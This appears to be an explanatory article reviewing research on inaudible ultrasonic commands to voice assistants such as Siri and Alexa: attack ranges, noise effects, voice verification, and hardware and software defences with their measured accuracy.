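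Researchers found that a voice assistant can receive commands that people nearby cannot hear, because a microphone's circuits can respond to sound above the range of human hearing and turn part of it into an ordinary speech signal. The assistant then processes the words as if somebody had spoken them.

### What DolphinAttack established

Zhang and colleagues tested nine phones, two tablets, two laptops, a smartwatch, a smart speaker and a car. The assistants included Siri, Google Now, Alexa and Cortana. Fifteen of the 16 models recognised a complete inaudible command. The iPhone 6 Plus responded to its wake phrase from 2 centimetres away but did not recognise the test command.

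The range was short and varied greatly. Across all the tests, devices' maximum response distances ranged from 2 to 175 centimetres. Eight of the 15 models that recognised a full command did so only within 31 centimetres, and three did so from more than a metre. Even among iPhones running the same assistant, the maximum distance varied from 4 to 175 centimetres. The researchers concluded that success depended heavily on the microphone and its circuits, and less on the speech recognition software.

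Background noise also reduced success. The researchers played recorded noise around the smartwatch to imitate three places, with these results:

| Simulated place | Noise (decibels) | "Hey Siri" recognised | "Turn on airplane mode" recognised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Office | 55–65 | 100% | 100% |
| Café | 65–75 | 100% | 80% |
| Street | 75–85 | 90% | 30% |

The success rate fell more for the longer command because a single misheard word counted as a failure. In a similar test of different languages, the researchers tried each command ten times. If they did the same here, the 30% represents three successes, so the decline is more reliable than the exact percentages.

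### Why greater range made the sound audible

Playing the sound at higher power extends the range, but it also makes the loudspeaker produce an audible version of the command, because loudspeakers distort in much the same way as microphones. Roy, Shen and colleagues, in *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2018), confirmed this by asking five volunteers to stand at marked places in a building and rate how loud the leaking sound was. They noted that one earlier attack had reached 3 metres only by becoming partly audible. Some of the sounds in the 2017 tests were also audible and sounded like crickets.

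The trade-off between range and audibility is steep. Doubling the range in open space requires a source 6 decibels stronger. In the model that Roy and colleagues used, the audible by-product grows with the square of the source's pressure, so its level rises by 12 decibels, twice as much as the intended sound.

Their system, LipRead, eased this trade-off and reached about 7.6 metres in a large room while keeping the leaked sound below their estimate of the hearing threshold. It also worked from outside a house with open windows, but failed when they and the doors were closed. They did not establish whether more power would overcome closed doors and windows or create new audible effects.

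Later attacks have worked from further away. A 2025 review of sensor weaknesses by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues puts the longest demonstrated range at about 20 metres. The review is also titled *SoK*, but is separate from the 2020 survey of attacks on speech recognition. It still lists audible leakage as a risk of using more power, and says longer-range attacks tend to be less portable.

### Silence does not settle identity

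A voice assistant that checks who is speaking can apply the same check to an inaudible command. In 2017, the Amazon Echo accepted its wake word from anyone, while Siri checked the voice in "Hey Siri" but not in the request that followed.

Zhang and colleagues measured the difference by enrolling one synthetic voice on an iPhone 4s and testing 89 others. The phone recognised a request to make a call in all 89 voices, but only 35 (39%) could wake it. That is a high acceptance rate for a voice check, but the enrolled voice was also synthetic, so the result does not show how often a stranger's voice would pass as a human owner's.

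An inaudible command may also be a poorer copy of the voice. For a single recording of "Hey", the researchers calculated a distortion score of 3.1 after ordinary playback and 7.6 after inaudible playback. Speech recognition usually works at scores below 8, so the word remained usable, but speaker verification might fail at lower scores because it depends on finer details. One word is very little evidence, but Xiao and colleagues also write that inaudible replayed commands "cannot easily pass" speaker verification.

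Roy and colleagues assumed that an attacker facing a voice check would already have a convincing synthetic copy of the user's voice. That was a demanding assumption in 2018, but much less so now that voice copying has improved. In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) included a copy of the owner's voice in their attack because, they wrote, assistants typically require voice authentication. They overstate how common this requirement is, since Google's and Amazon's assistants answer guests. Where a check exists, it still helps against an attacker who has no copy of the user's voice.

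### Defences in the microphone

The most direct defence is a microphone that doesn't respond to ultrasound, which is sound too high for people to hear. Zhang and colleagues reported that the iPhone 6 Plus resisted well, which suggests that a mass-market product can provide at least substantial protection. For microphones that do respond, they proposed but did not build a circuit that would detect an ultrasonic command and subtract the speech it had produced. Ordinary speech should be unaffected because it is unrelated to any ultrasound in the room.

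Xiao and colleagues judge that limiting a microphone's response to ultrasound is cheap and has little effect on normal use. They give their highest ratings for cost, inconvenience and maintenance to adding redundant sensors. They also argue that the distortion behind these attacks is common in microphones and that designers cannot eliminate it. Limiting the response can still help, because a microphone that admits less ultrasound has less of it to distort.

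Manufacturers may not know which microphones are vulnerable. According to the same review, standard tests concentrate on how accurately a sensor measures the signals it is meant to receive and largely leave out its response to other signals. Datasheets do not list the resulting weaknesses, so a manufacturer that wanted a safer microphone would have to test for them itself.

Filtering out ultrasound to protect against inaudible commands could also interfere with liveness detection. VoiceGesture detects a moving mouth from high-frequency sound reflected back to the phone's microphone, so it would stop working if the filter removed those reflections.

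Better microphones also don't protect devices people already own. In *MetaGuardian*, Ning, Wang and Tang (2025) designed a 3D-printed resin attachment that sits over the microphone. Small cavities inside it absorb ultrasound, while separate channels let speech through. The filtering part occupies less than one cubic centimetre and needs no power or software.

They tested the attachment on nine devices, and it blocked every inaudible attack they tried at the distances where earlier studies had found the attacks effective. These were controlled tests, so results could be worse in everyday use. The attachment's main advantage over a new microphone or a software update is that owners can fit it without the manufacturer's help, but they first have to know about the problem and care enough to cover the microphone.

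### Recognising inaudible commands in software

A software defence looks for signs that the speech reaching the assistant began as ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on ten recordings of "Hey Siri" and tested it on 14 others, half of them inaudible attacks. It classified all 14 correctly. Even if the 14 recordings were independent, a perfect score would be compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 81%, by the same calculation as for the early replay experiments. All the recordings also used synthetic voices saying the same phrase, so the test showed that detection was possible but did not measure how well it would work.

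LipRead's defence detects the microphone's distortion, which adds a faint copy of the command multiplied by itself. Part of this copy lies at frequencies below those of a human voice, and its strength rises and falls with the speech. Because the square of a number is never negative, the copy also makes the sound wave slightly lopsided. The detector measures the energy at these low frequencies, how closely it follows the speech, and how lopsided the wave is.

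Roy and colleagues recorded five hours of human commands and seven hours of attacks. Their detector caught 98% of the attacks (its recall), and 97% of the commands it flagged were attacks (its precision). Very loud background noise caused more false alarms, but deliberate attempts to hide the clues made little difference.

Precision depends on how many attacks the test contains, so it doesn't directly show how often the detector would refuse its owner. If the test had the same mix as the recordings, the share of genuine commands flagged would be

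$$0.98 \times \left(\frac{1}{0.97} - 1\right) \times \frac{7}{5} \approx 4.2\%.$$

A household that gives 20 commands a day would then get nearly one false alarm a day. Roy and colleagues reported better figures, 99% for both measures, in a normal home without much interference. They also acknowledged having no formal proof that an attacker could not defeat the detector.

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *EarArray*, argued that a sophisticated attacker could remove such traces. Their method instead compares the loudness at several microphones. Speech waves are long (about 69 centimetres at 500 hertz) and bend around a small device, so all its microphones receive similar levels. Ultrasound waves are less than 2 centimetres long, and the device blocks much of the sound from reaching the microphones on its far side. Air also absorbs ultrasound faster than speech, but this probably contributes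 little over the width of the device.

EarArray detected inaudible commands with 99% accuracy and identified the attacker's direction with almost 98%. However, the researchers tested it on two arrays they had built themselves, with microphones facing different ways. Many phones have microphones on several sides, but popular smart speakers usually have them all on top, where the acoustic shadow should be weaker. In 2018, Roy and colleagues had also tried a method based on differences in loudness. They rejected it because they found an attack that produced differences similar to those of ordinary speech, and because the method would not work on devices with only one or two microphones. The 99% figure is therefore better evidence that EarArray can detect the attacks it was tested on than that it can detect attacks by somebody who knows how it works.

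Ning and colleagues argue that a detector based on features of the recorded signal often fails on a different device because that device's microphone changes those features. Newer detectors address this by learning what normal speech looks like and flagging departures from it, so their designers do not need examples of every attack on every device.

In *Learning Normality is Enough* (2023), Li, Ji and colleagues tested one such detector, NormDetect, on 383,320 samples from 24 devices. Its average equal error rate was 2.23%. At that rate, a household giving 20 commands a day would have one refused about every two days. In *MicGuard* (2024), Liu, Lin and colleagues extended the approach to commands carried by light or electromagnetic signals. MicGuard first checks for a steady tone that some attacks leave in the recording, then for unusual disorder in the spectrum. Across 16 devices, it rated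 a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal recording 98% of the time on average.

These results are good evidence that software detection can work on devices other than the one it was designed for. But both figures are averages, so the detector could still do badly on some devices. Some replay detectors may help too. *Void*, a liveness detector from 2020, was also resilient to inaudible commands.

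Liu and colleagues warn that some detection systems may raise an alarm only after the assistant has carried out the command, while others switch off the microphone and so interrupt normal use. A manufacturer could avoid the first problem by having the assistant check each command before acting on it. The manufacturer would also have to install the detection software itself, because outside programs cannot access the necessary audio on many assistants.

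Liu and colleagues propose continuously interfering with inaudible commands instead of trying to detect them. In their SUAD defence, the phone's own loudspeaker constantly emits an inaudible signal that makes such commands unrecognisable but leaves ordinary speech intact. It blocked more than 98% of attempts across three types of attack. *EarArray* objects to defences that constantly emit ultrasound, citing links to headaches, nausea and hearing loss in people and noting that ultrasound repels cats and dogs. Liu and colleagues reply in part that the signal can be weak because the phone's loudspeaker is close to its microphone. The 98% figure doesn't measure whether people and pets would tolerate the signal all day.

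### Whether current devices remain exposed

Evidence from 2025 suggests that at least some phones were still vulnerable eight years after DolphinAttack. Liu and colleagues sent inaudible commands through a solid surface to six smartphones and reported median activation rates above 89.8%. This attack has different practical limits from one through the air, because someone must first gain access to a place where the victim leaves the phone. The result is still relevant to attacks through the air, because both kinds exploit the same weakness in the microphone.

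Xiao and colleagues, whose review appeared at a security conference in February 2026, also treat the weakness as current. They judge that ultrasonic attacks on microphones need no detailed knowledge of the target's sensor, because the underlying distortion is so common. They base this on published attacks, not a survey of devices on sale. Six phones are too few to show what share of current models would respond, and the tests did not include smart speakers.
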